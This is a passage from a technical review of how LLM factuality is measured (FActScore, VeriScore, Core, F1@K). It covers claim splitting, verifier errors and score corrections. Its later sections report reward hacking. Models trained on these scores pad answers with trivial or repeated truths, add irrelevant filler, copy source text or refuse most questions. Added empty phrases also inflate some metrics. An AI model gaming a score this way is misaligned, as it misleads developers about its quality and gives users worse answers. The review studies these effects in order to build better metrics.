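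The right standard therefore depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a short claim is acceptable needs the method with the most accurate verdicts, which may not split the claim. *TriQua* treats direct checking as a strong baseline for short claims. Estimating factual precision requires a split with good coverage, good coherence and a consistent unit, even if a coarser split would produce better verdicts on whole sentences.

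*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* tries to satisfy both standards. It trains a decomposer with a reward that combines the accuracy of the final verdict with a checklist that tests each subclaim for problems such as missing qualifiers and invented content. The decomposer produces an average of 8.1 subclaims per text, compared with 22.9 for the FActScore prompt and 1.7 for Lu and colleagues' method. Its average F1 across six test settings is 71.75%, about two points higher than with VeriScore's prompt and six higher than with Lu and colleagues' method.

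But the checklist covers only the subclaims that the decomposer produced, so it cannot detect a missing one. The verdict part of the reward discourages dropping the only false claim in a sentence, because the system would then wrongly accept the sentence. Dropping a true claim, or one of two false ones, would change the factuality score but not the verdict, so it does not lower the reward.

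## Errors in checking the claims, and correcting the score for them

Splitting a text well does not guarantee a correct score, because the verifier can still label the subclaims wrongly. Min and colleagues put the error rate of FActScore's automatic version at under 2%, which sounds as if the verifier mislabels fewer than two claims in a hundred. But their error rate compares only the final scores:

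error rate = |automatic score − human score|

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can therefore cancel out, as in the earlier example of a correct score with 30 wrong labels.

A checker that labels claims at random can come closer to the human factuality score than one that consults evidence. In the study, random labeling gave every text generator a score of 50%, which was 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 points from the one for ChatGPT. A checker that used a small LLaMA model to read Wikipedia passages was off by 14.1 and 17.1 points, although it was much better at identifying unsupported claims.

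The figure of under 2% also depends on using different checkers for different text generators. The LLaMA-based checker with the statistical test achieves it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but not for PerplexityAI, and no checker stayed within two points for all three. Without human labels for a new text generator, nobody can tell which checker to choose.

### A nearly correct average from many wrong labels

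Min and colleagues also measured how well each checker labels individual claims. They used F1, which here combines the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejects. From F1 we can work out roughly how many labels were wrong. Let g be the share of claims that people marked as unsupported and r the share that the checker rejected. Then

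correctly rejected claims = F1 × (g + r) ÷ 2

For ChatGPT's biographies, g is 41.7%. The LLaMA-based checker with the statistical test rejected 41.3% and had an F1 of 0.705, so it correctly rejected about 29.3% of all claims. It therefore wrongly accepted about 12.4% and wrongly rejected 12.0%. The same calculation for two text generators and two checkers gives:

| Biographies by | Checker | Error in the score | Wrongly accepted, per 100 claims | Wrongly rejected, per 100 claims |
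|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | LLaMA-based | 1.4 points | 9 | 10 |
| InstructGPT | ChatGPT-based | 5.1 points | 9 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA-based | 0.4 points | 12 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-based | 6.8 points | 11 | 4 |

The numbers of wrong labels are approximate, because FActScore averages over biographies while F1 pools all the claims. Still, the most accurate score in the table comes from the checker with the most wrong labels, about 24 in every hundred. The ChatGPT-based checker makes fewer mistakes, but most of them come from accepting claims it should reject, which raises the score. It is the better choice for correcting the errors in a biography, even though its score is further from the human one.

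Relying on mistakes to cancel out is risky, because the balance depends on how accurate the text is. Let p be the factual precision of a text, a the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the relation

expected score = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

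The first term counts correct acceptances, and the second counts wrong ones. If the verifier is imperfect, the score tends to be too high for inaccurate texts, because they contain many false claims that the verifier can wrongly accept, and too low for accurate texts.

On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA-based checker accepted about 79% of supported claims and rejected about 70% of unsupported ones. At these rates, the mistakes cancel out when about 59% of the claims are supported, which is close to ChatGPT's human score of 58.3%. PerplexityAI's human score was 71.5%. The formula predicts that the checker would give it about 65%, and the checker gave it 61.6%. The same error rates that barely changed ChatGPT's score can therefore account for much of the underestimate for PerplexityAI.

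### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

A verifier can reject a supported claim because the search missed the evidence or because the verifier misjudged it. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT-based verifier, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model from the right one. Some claims are hard to settle from a few passages. For example, a verifier may have to read the whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

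Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated errors in finding evidence from errors in using it. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, using small collections of evidence in which the right passages were easy to find. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system labelled 34 claims as lacking enough evidence when the correct answer was "supported" or "refuted", although it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the system's validation rules overturned it.

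One of the 18 concerned a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model correctly reasoned that a passage it had been given refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, the validation rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Better search therefore matters when evidence is hard to find, but it cannot correct a verifier that misjudges evidence it already has.

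Verifiers often err by being too strict. *Peerify* (2026), which tests verifiers on claims from peer reviews, includes a manual inspection of 150 errors made by five verifiers. In 55% of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not accept the claim because the passage did not repeat a fine detail, such as an exact count. In 36%, the search had missed the right passage.

Two verifiers with the same overall accuracy can give very different scores if one is stricter. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on 11 datasets. On one set of long answers, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. A smaller specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. If 80% of a text's claims were supported, a verifier with GPT-4-turbo's rates would report about 64% as supported,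 and one with those rates swapped would report about 49%.

### Scoring the same responses again

In their comparison of training methods, Amatya and colleagues examined how much a score changes when someone repeats the measurement or alters one of its settings. They ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, and the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. One reworded claim is enough to make two lists differ, so the scores may have changed much less than the lists. In a separate check with SAFE, they evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, so a difference of that size between two models could easily be noise.

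The verification step may be more stable. *ElementCheck* reran its verification step three times on the same sentences, and balanced accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points. But individual labels can change even when accuracy stays the same, and Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeating an identical request could produce a different verdict.

Switching from web search to Wikipedia had a much larger effect, even though the verifier stayed the same. For the model without extra training, precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the two sources led to the same verdict on 73% of its claims. Two of the trained models scored slightly below this model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, so it mostly added evidence rather than contradicting Wikipedia.

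A pipeline also needs a rule for responses that contain no checkable claims, because dividing zero supported claims by zero claims gives no answer. Amatya and colleagues score such responses as zero. This hardly matters for models that write at length, but one of the trained models, FAITH, usually answered in a single word. On a set of general questions, its precision was 0.101 counting responses without checkable claims as zero and 0.781 excluding them.

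The ratio of these two numbers implies that only about 13% of FAITH's responses (roughly 32 of 248) contained any claims. The untrained model scored 0.618 on the same questions, so FAITH scores far below it under one rule and well above it under the other. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but the first mixes accuracy with how often the model makes checkable claims, and the second describes only a small, unusual part of the responses. Readers need to know the share of empty responses to interpret either number.

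### What the audit of 300 claims implies

Amatya and colleagues also compared VeriScore's labels with human ones. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from six models without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim, they read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. If the evidence was not enough to decide, they marked the claim "cannot tell", which the analysis counts as unsupported because VeriScore does the same.

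The two annotators agreed on 203 claims. Among these, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It therefore rejects many claims that the search results support, so Amatya and colleagues conclude that its precision is, if anything, too low.

With these two percentages, we can estimate how much too low. Let P be the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. About 97% of the accepted claims have support, and so do about 35% of the rejected ones. Adding the two groups gives

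estimated precision = 0.97 × P + 0.35 × (1 − P)

For a reported score of 35%, about what the untrained model scored on biographies, the estimate is 0.34 + 0.23 = 0.57, or 57%. It is higher than the reported score because almost two thirds of the claims were rejected, so even a moderate share of wrong rejections adds many supported claims. For a reported score of 62%, the estimate is 73%. The correction is zero at a reported score of about 92% and would lower any score above that.

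This calculation uses the results for accepted and rejected claims separately because the sample has a different mix of the two than ordinary biographies do. Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample between them, whereas VeriScore rejects most of the claims in ordinary biographies. The overall agreement of 84% in the sample therefore would not describe a typical biography.

The same method also helps to interpret the difference between web search and Wikipedia. Among the claims on which the annotators agreed about the Wikipedia evidence, the verifier was right about 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. Correcting the untrained model's Wikipedia score of 14% in this way gives

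0.76 × 0.14 + 0.22 × 0.86 = 0.30

So the corrected scores are about 57% for the web and 30% for Wikipedia, which are further apart than the original 35% and 14%. The web scores higher because it contains support for more of the claims, and the verifier's mistakes do not appear to explain the gap.

### How far to trust the correction

The 57% estimate is rough. The published percentages imply that VeriScore rejected only about 80 of the 203 agreed claims, and that about 28 of those rejections were wrong. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong rejections could plausibly be between 25% and 45%, which would give a corrected score of about 50% to 63%.

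That range covers only chance variation in the sample. The two annotators helped write the study, and the calculation leaves out another 58 claims on which they disagreed. These were probably harder cases, and VeriScore's label necessarily differed from one annotator's on each. The sample also contained roughly equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, although most supported claims in real responses are relevant. If VeriScore makes more mistakes on one kind than the other, the percentages will be inaccurate for a real biography.

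The correction also doesn't fix errors caused by missing search results. The annotators judged each claim only by the evidence the search had found, so they counted a true claim as unsupported if the search had found nothing about it, just as VeriScore did. The 57% therefore estimates the share of claims that the search results support, and the share that is true could be higher.

The formula also corrects too little when it is applied to a more accurate model. The 35% is the share of rejected claims that have support, and this share rises as texts become more accurate, because there are fewer unsupported claims to reject. In the example above, VeriScore accepts about 60% of supported claims (34 of every 57) and rejects about 98% of unsupported ones. At the same rates, VeriScore would report about 57% for a model with a precision of 95%, and the formula would raise this only to 70%, still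 25 points too low.

For a different model, it is better to use the rates a and b from the earlier formula. Solving that formula for p gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

corrected score = (reported score + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

With a reported 57%, a = 0.60 and b = 0.98, this gives the correct 95%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and it also applies to estimating how common a disease is from a medical test that sometimes errs. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the score and the error rates. For a verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 and a reported score of 30%, they estimate that an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled examples.

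This method assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can mislead when the rates differ. In that study, language models graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions in multiple subjects. On biology questions, one grader was barely better than chance for Gemma's answers (a + b − 1 was 0.09) but clearly better for Qwen's (0.38). In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Because the correction divides by a + b − 1, a small mismatch in the rates causes a large error when the grader is weak.

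Factuality verifiers can also misjudge some models more than others. On one set of news summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo misestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 for large ones. Amatya and colleagues' audit has only 203 agreed claims, about 34 per model, which is too few to measure a separate rate for each model, so it remains unknown whether VeriScore is harsher on some of them than others. The pooled formula applies the same increasing linear adjustment to every score, so it cannot change the models' ranking. It shrinks every gap by 38%, so a ten-point lead becomes about six points.

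### Whether metrics respond to facts or to wording

Comparing scores with human labels shows how often a verifier is wrong, but not why. One possible reason is that it relies too much on wording. Godbole and Jia found that in summaries and long answers, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source. The verifiers were also more likely to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

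*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested this by editing summaries. The metrics it tested compare a summary with its source document and score it, usually without splitting it into subclaims. One test used summaries that people had minimally edited to remove factual errors, and others that GPT-4 had edited in ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing or reordering sentences. A good metric's score should rise when errors are removed and stay about the same after GPT-4's edits.

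In another test, they took word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built two phrases from them: "the document discusses" and, with slight variations for each metric, "The summary entails the information the document discusses". Neither phrase contains any facts from the source, so adding either one to a summary should not raise its score.

| Metric | How it works | Rises after a factual correction | Rises after an added phrase |
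|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Generates and answers questions | No | No |
| SummaC-Conv | Tests whether one sentence follows from another | No | Yes |
| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Models trained for scoring | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT-DA | Prompts GPT-4o-mini for a score | Yes | Barely |

Adding one of the phrases to a summary raised its score on the four susceptible metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the summaries. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace chose because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score for a sentence about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The sentence would still count as unsupported with the usual cut-off of 0.5. In an AlignScore example, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change the label from unsupported to supported.

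Only ChatGPT-DA did well on both tests, but it had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace had it score statements against Wikipedia articles that they had altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a true statement that the altered article didn't support a higher score than a false statement that the article did support. With the original articles, it scored the unsupported statement higher in only 0.2% of cases. The model was evidently relying partly on what it had learned in training. This would be a problem for a score meant to measure support from a particular source, especially when the source is newer than the model.

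These results apply most directly to verifiers that receive whole summaries. The effect on a full pipeline could differ, because a decomposer might discard "the document discusses" or turn it into a separate subclaim. But AlignScore and MiniCheck also verify subclaims, and the same sensitivity to wording could affect their labels there.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite requirement, that a score should fall steadily as a text becomes less accurate. The researchers took 100 questions with reference answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset and produced five versions of each answer. The first is a faithful paraphrase, and a language model introduced more errors in each of the next four. In an answer about American independence, for example, the date 4 July 1776 becomes 5 August 1776 and then 5 August 1781. By the last version, the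 answer also states that the colonies were escaping Spanish rule.

They then had several methods score all 500 answers against the reference answers. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, has a metric that splits the answer and the reference into claims and compares them. A cheaper variant uses one language model to split the text and a smaller model to test whether each claim follows from the reference. In the remaining methods, a language model simply grades the answer. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the five levels of corruption, where −1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Kendall's measures only whether the answers are in the right order.

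| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus a smaller model, two versions | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| Direct grading, six models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

The methods that split the text did better, even with the same language model. Llama 3.3 70B had a Kendall correlation of −0.94 when it split the text and −0.86 when it graded directly, though the choice of model could still explain part of the difference between the methods. The RAGAS score also fell from about 1 to 0.2, which matches the test's design, in which the most corrupted answers keep about a fifth of the facts. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, gave much flatter scores and often penalised correct answers.

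The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, so the models are now old. Every method was given the correct answer to compare against, so the test doesn't measure failures to find evidence. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not try edits that leave the facts unchanged. They point out that a metric can track real errors closely and still give a text a higher score when an empty phrase is added. The cheaper variant is a particular concern because its second component compares sentences in the same way as SummaC-Conv, whose scores were wrongly raised by the added phrases. RAGAS may be more resistant, since the phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini's scores when it rated summaries directly, but neither study tested RAGAS with them.

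## What happens when models are trained or prompted to score higher

Ramprasad and Wallace added their empty phrases by hand. A language model trained to get a higher factuality score can learn similar tricks without anyone planning them, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever raised the score, even if it didn't make the text more accurate.

A model trained or prompted to score higher can exploit the score by changing what it writes, and the pipeline may still be working as intended. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that Biden is a human. The biography would be useless, but its score of 100% would be correct because every claim in it has support. An accidental pipeline error, such as a decomposer dropping a false claim, makes the score wrong without changing the text.

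Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high factuality score is normally a sign of knowledge, because a model that makes dozens of specific claims has to know a lot to get most of them right. But a model trained to score higher can learn easier ways to raise its score, such as writing less, stating the obvious, repeating itself or changing the subject. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the usual term, reward hacking, for cases where raising the score on an imperfect measure worsens performance on the true objective.

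### Trivial and repetitive biographies

Jiang and colleagues trained two models to write bad biographies. They wrote a few examples by hand, had the open model Mistral 7B produce more in the same style, and trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. Some biographies consist of statements true of almost anyone, such as "Song Kang won't live forever". Others repeat one easy fact in different words, for example that Kalki Koechlin is Indian, comes from India and hails from India.

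| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the Core filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model must have learned at least one fact about a person before it can repeat one. Both models learned by imitating examples, and their training didn't use a factuality score. The experiment therefore shows that such texts score well, but not that training on FActScore would produce them.

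### How Core chooses subclaims

Core is a filter that removes repetitive and obvious subclaims before the verifier sees them. It gives each subclaim a weight for how informative it is, then looks for the set with the largest total weight:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of subclaim i, and xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps the subclaim and 0 if it doesn't. No kept subclaim may follow from another, and at least a set share of them must follow from the sentences they came from.

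The weights depend on a list of background claims that hold for nearly anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model estimates the probability P of the subclaim given each background claim, and Core uses the highest of these estimates:

w = −log P

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99% to the claim that Song Kang has a name and 0.1% to the claim that Song Kang graduated from Konkuk University. Their weights are then 0.01 and 6.9. Core also subtracts a small amount from each weight and leaves out the most obvious claims, whose weights become negative. The verifier checks the remaining claims, which count equally in the score.

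The Core filter reduces twenty paraphrases of one fact to a single claim. It also stops a model from earning credit by listing every possible answer. For example, if a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, checking the two halves separately gives a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined statement, which is false, so the score is 0%.

Core also changes the scores of ordinary texts. One sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields four subclaims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he had this role on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. Each of the first three follows from the next, so Core keeps only the last. If the year were wrong, the sentence would score 0% with Core and 75% without it. Because Core counts claims differently, the fall from 54.0% to 49.6% for ordinary biographies doesn't show that the original score was too high.

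Most of GPT-2's subclaims (82.2%) had support, so its 0.7% score does not mean that nearly everything it wrote was false. Core probably removed almost all of the subclaims and left little that could count as supported. How well the filter works also depends on the decomposer. With the R-ND prompt, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 48.3% after filtering and its trivial ones 43.6%, a gap of less than five points.

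### False biographies with true padding

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding can make up for errors. They extracted the supported subclaims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn about half of them into false ones, and had GPT-4o combine the results into new texts. They then added sentences from the models trained to write trivial or repetitive biographies. Adding fewer than ten sentences was enough to give the corrupted biographies a higher FActScore than the clean ones. With Core, the score stayed fairly stable and never exceeded the clean biographies' score.

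Padding a text with trivial truths raises its score, as repeating subclaims does. Adding ten such truths to a text with ten true and ten false claims raises the score from 50% to 67% without removing any errors.

This is convincing evidence that padding inflates FActScore, but it is a fairly easy test for Core because Core's list of background claims includes "has some abilities" and "somebody knows" the person, and nearly the same statements appear in the examples used to train the bad models. A model trained to score highly on Core might learn to produce vague statements that are not on the list. Core also needs a separate relevance check to remove true facts about other subjects, since these are informative and not repetitive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core can't stop every kind of manipulation. They also didn't compare its scores with human labels, because they considered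 reliable labels too hard to obtain.

### Training directly on the score

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on factuality scores. The model writes several answers to each question, a faster version of VeriScore checks them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that rewarding only precision can lead to shorter and less detailed answers. For example, suppose a model could make 5 claims that are each 95% likely to be right, 10 that are 70% likely and 15 that are 40% likely. Making only the first 5 gives an expected precision of 95%. Making all 30 lowers it to 59%, but the answer then contains about 18 true claims instead of about 5. Before using reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate the most precise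 of ten answers to each question. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Rewarding detail as well as precision can also lead a model to give correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

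The final design adds a reward for relevance:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model chooses the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance, and the researchers tried different values of them. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. All figures in the table are averages over six sets of questions.

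| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

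The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had raised both its precision and its number of supported claims with general statements that were less relevant to the question. Counting supported claims is therefore a way to detect answers that are too short, but not this kind of padding.

The precision reward alone didn't make answers less detailed here, probably because the formula adds 1 to T, the total number of claims. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98, so the formula discourages very short answers.

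The study's main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. It did well on all the measures, but people did not check the results. The study used VeriScore for both training and testing, although in different versions. The win rate is also not fully independent of the training, because the relevance reward comes from a similar comparison by a different language model.

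### Judging the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared a VeriScore reward, without the extra terms, with an all-or-nothing reward. To set the all-or-nothing reward, a language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests.

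| Training | Unsupported claims in biographies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 53.9 |

In the examples that Chen, Asai and colleagues examined, the model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer, more superficial text. They conclude that such a model can raise its score with irrelevant facts or trivially true statements. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The higher precision here reflects a real improvement, because the model removed false claims and kept the true ones.

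The all-or-nothing reward has weaknesses too. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has only a 21% chance, so the reward favors short answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting away from the original model (the KL penalty), the model started writing very short, uninformative answers. The reward also doesn't penalize made-up claims that no document mentions, because only contradictions count.

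Making the reward binary isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. When the researchers converted VeriScore to a binary reward with a 50% cut-off, answer quality still fell. They attribute the better results to combining a binary reward with a judgement of the whole answer.

### Five training methods on one model

The improvements in such studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, questions and measures. Amatya and colleagues therefore applied five published training methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the results with VeriScore. One of them, which they call FactGRPO, comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The table shows their results for biographies. In the last two columns, claims count as correct only if they are both supported and relevant, and K is 20.

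| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@K, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

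FAITH has the highest precision, but its biographies average only three words and 0.4 supported claims. Its developers trained it on short answers to factual questions. Apart from FAITH's filtered precision, the only statistically significant improvement on biographies or general questions is FactGRPO's 0.017 increase in filtered F1@K on biographies. No method did significantly better than the untrained model on either of two short-answer tests.

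These results don't show that the methods fail when developers use them as intended. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number of steps. They say the result shows what a tenth of the training budget achieves and isn't a test of the method itself.

They also tested some of the models the original developers released. FactAlign's version wrote about as many claims as the model it started from, so its improvement can't come from saying less. Its supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and its unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0.

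KnowRL's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its correct answers fell from 9 to 2 out of 500 questions. The score leaves out refusals, and the model's refusal rate had risen from 10% to 93%. Part of KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, attempting an answer earns an average of 3p − 1 points, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds.

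### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term *filler claims* for claims that are supported but irrelevant to the question. Asked to write about the garden designer Diego Suarez, FactGRPO wrote that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The precision part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. By the same formula, a biography with 10 supported claims out of 25 would get 0.38. The biography could gain only 0.1 more if it were preferred for relevance, so the reward strongly favours the answer about garden designers in general.

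That example comes from a first run without the relevance reward, but adding the reward made no measurable difference during the short training. It is less clear whether FactGRPO's training caused the filler. Amatya and colleagues found filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each method that wrote at length, and FactGRPO's share, 36%, was at the bottom of that range. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported ones gives 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On general questions, the figures are 4.4 and 4.0. The reward clearly favours filler, but there is only weak evidence that this model learned to write more of it. The drop in win rate in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, after much longer training, is stronger evidence that models can learn to do so.

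### What F1@K encourages

F1@K was meant to prevent models from scoring well by saying little, and it does give FAITH a score close to zero. But it can encourage guessing. As long as the number of supported claims S is below K, the formula for F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K)

While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S ÷ (T + K), which is half the current score. For example, an answer with 12 supported claims (S) out of 28 (T) has an F1@K of 0.50 when K is 20, so adding any claim with more than a 25% chance of being supported raises the expected score. A guess with a one-in-three chance would therefore raise the expected F1@K, even though it would lower the expected precision. Once S reaches K, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

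Filler is almost certain to be supported, so F1@K discourages short answers but not padding. The choice of K can also affect whether a result counts as an improvement. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23 for biographies, FactGRPO's one significant gain was no longer significant.

### How relevance filters change the incentive

A relevance filter can remove the benefit of filler, depending on whether the claims it rejects still count toward the total. Suppose the answer about Leon Wildes contained 30 supported claims, but only the one about his profession was relevant. Its precision would be 100% if the filter excluded the other 29, as SAFE does, but 3% if it counted them as failures.

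If a response's only relevant claim is supported, its precision is 100%, but its F1@K is about 0.10 when K is 20, because F1@K also measures recall. Removing irrelevant claims and measuring recall therefore work better together than separately. The filter that removes the claims also has to be accurate, and the one that Amatya and colleagues used was often wrong when it removed a claim. Training a model with that filter could teach it to leave out relevant facts that the filter tends to reject.

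### When a penalty leads to a different shortcut

Fixing one shortcut can lead a model to another, as Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from passages it received, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence almost always has support. If s is the share of supported sentences among those the model writes itself, c the share among copied ones, and ρ the proportion of sentences it copies, then

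reward = s + ρ × (c − s)

Because c is larger than s, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable. In the table, an empty sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone. For example, "The song was released" is an empty sentence when the question is about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
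|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The reward rose in all three cases, but the answers got worse. With the reward alone, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions.

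Pham and colleagues' solution is to give credit only to sentences that are supported, not copied and not empty. Each sentence gets its own reward, so a copied one no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Checkers not used in the training measured both changes. Like Core, this approach gives no credit for obvious truths, but Pham and colleagues also tested the effect of training on the revised reward, which Jiang and colleagues didn't do.

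### Rewarding coverage alone

Rewarding precision can make models say too little, and rewarding coverage might correct this. Some recent methods reward coverage using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. A language model checks which points the answer covers, and the reward is the weighted share of points covered.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions in *Eat Your Precision*. They define precision as the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, which is stricter than FActScore's definition. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

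| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
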